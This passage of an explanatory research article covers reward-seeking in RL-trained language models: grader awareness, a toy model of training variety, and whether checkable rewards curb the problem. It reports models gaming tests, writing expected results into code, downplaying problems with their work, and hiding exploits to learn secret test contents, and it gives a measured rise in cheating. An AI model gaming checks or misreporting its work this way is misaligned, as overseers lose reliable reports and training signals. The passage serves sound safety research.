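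Two checks support the method. The researchers trained three models to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership, and on short coding tasks the method correctly identified whom each model aimed to please. The method also found a gap of 86 points in a version of gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat on tests, compared with 33 points in the unmodified model.

The trend may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The o3 results also come from intermediate versions without safety training, and mostly from coding, so they don't establish that a released assistant treats a judge of harmlessness the same way.

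Newer models, however, show signs of grader awareness. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 had an internal representation of its grader, and that steering the model away from that representation changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. Written rules could make a grader easier to predict, because a policy can learn the text that its judge applies. The same text describes what the developers want, so a faithful policy and a reward-seeking one will act alike until the judge misapplies the rules.

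### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Developers often respond to a narrow exploit by training on more varied tasks. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to propose that more variety could make reward-seeking more likely.

For example, suppose a developer can run 10,000 training attempts, split evenly across tasks. With 10 tasks, the policy can practice a trick that works on only one task up to 1,000 times. With 1,000 tasks, it can practice that trick at most 10 times. In either case, it can practice working out what the grader rewards on all 10,000 attempts, provided that what it learns on one task carries over to the others.

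In the toy model, reward-seeking wins on a single task only if it already earns more than local tricks or improves faster than they do. Adding tasks helps reward-seeking when it has an advantage on average and carries over to other tasks at least as well as the tricks do. The model assumes, unrealistically according to its author, that improving a local trick does not improve reward-seeking.

One objection to the toy model is that arithmetic and sincere instruction-following also carry over between tasks, yet neither is a form of reward-seeking. Task variety alone therefore doesn't explain why a policy would pursue its grader's approval instead of the user's goal. Some tasks must also give more reward for pleasing the grader than for serving the user, which happens when the judge is flawed.

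In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues note that discussion of how traits spread during reinforcement learning relies mostly on qualitative arguments. They introduce a mathematical framework that measures the training pressures behind this spread, so that researchers can compare and test these arguments.

### Can checkable rewards remove the problem?

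One option is to avoid judges wherever a program can check the result. Flattery doesn't help code pass a unit test, and a correct final answer in mathematics is hard to fake. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, a fixed rule for checking mathematics answers held up much better than a small AI judge.

But a test covers only what its author thought to check. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current systems routinely write the expected test results into their code and downplay problems with their work. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about secret tests.

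Khursheed and colleagues measured how such behaviour spreads. They trained gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks with exploitable tests, then gave it new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. Its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. Models trained on a constitution that forbade gaming evaluations also learned to cheat, and mixing more constitutional training into the coding runs did not reduce the cheating. The constitutional training rewarded answers to separate questions about the constitution, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a judge inspected the code.

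Checks also cover helpfulness much better than harmlessness.

| Quality | What a program can check | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | A final answer in mathematics, or whether code passes its tests | Whether the reasoning is sound and the code works in untested cases |
| Following instructions | Length, format and required or forbidden words | Whether the answer meets the user's actual need |
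| Use of sources | Whether a link works or a quotation appears in a document | Whether the source supports the claim |
| Harmful actions | Whether an agent ran a forbidden command or opened a protected file | Whether a permitted action causes damage |
| Harmful information | Whether the text contains an item from a fixed list | Whether an explanation would help someone do harm |
| Refusals | Whether the model declined a prompt that people had labelled safe | Whether the label is right and the refusal is useful |

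The checks for harm work best when a developer can specify in advance what is forbidden. They are much weaker for conversations about medicines or chemicals, where the same sentence may protect one user and help another hurt someone. For those conversations, training still needs a person or a model to judge what the user is likely to do with the answer.
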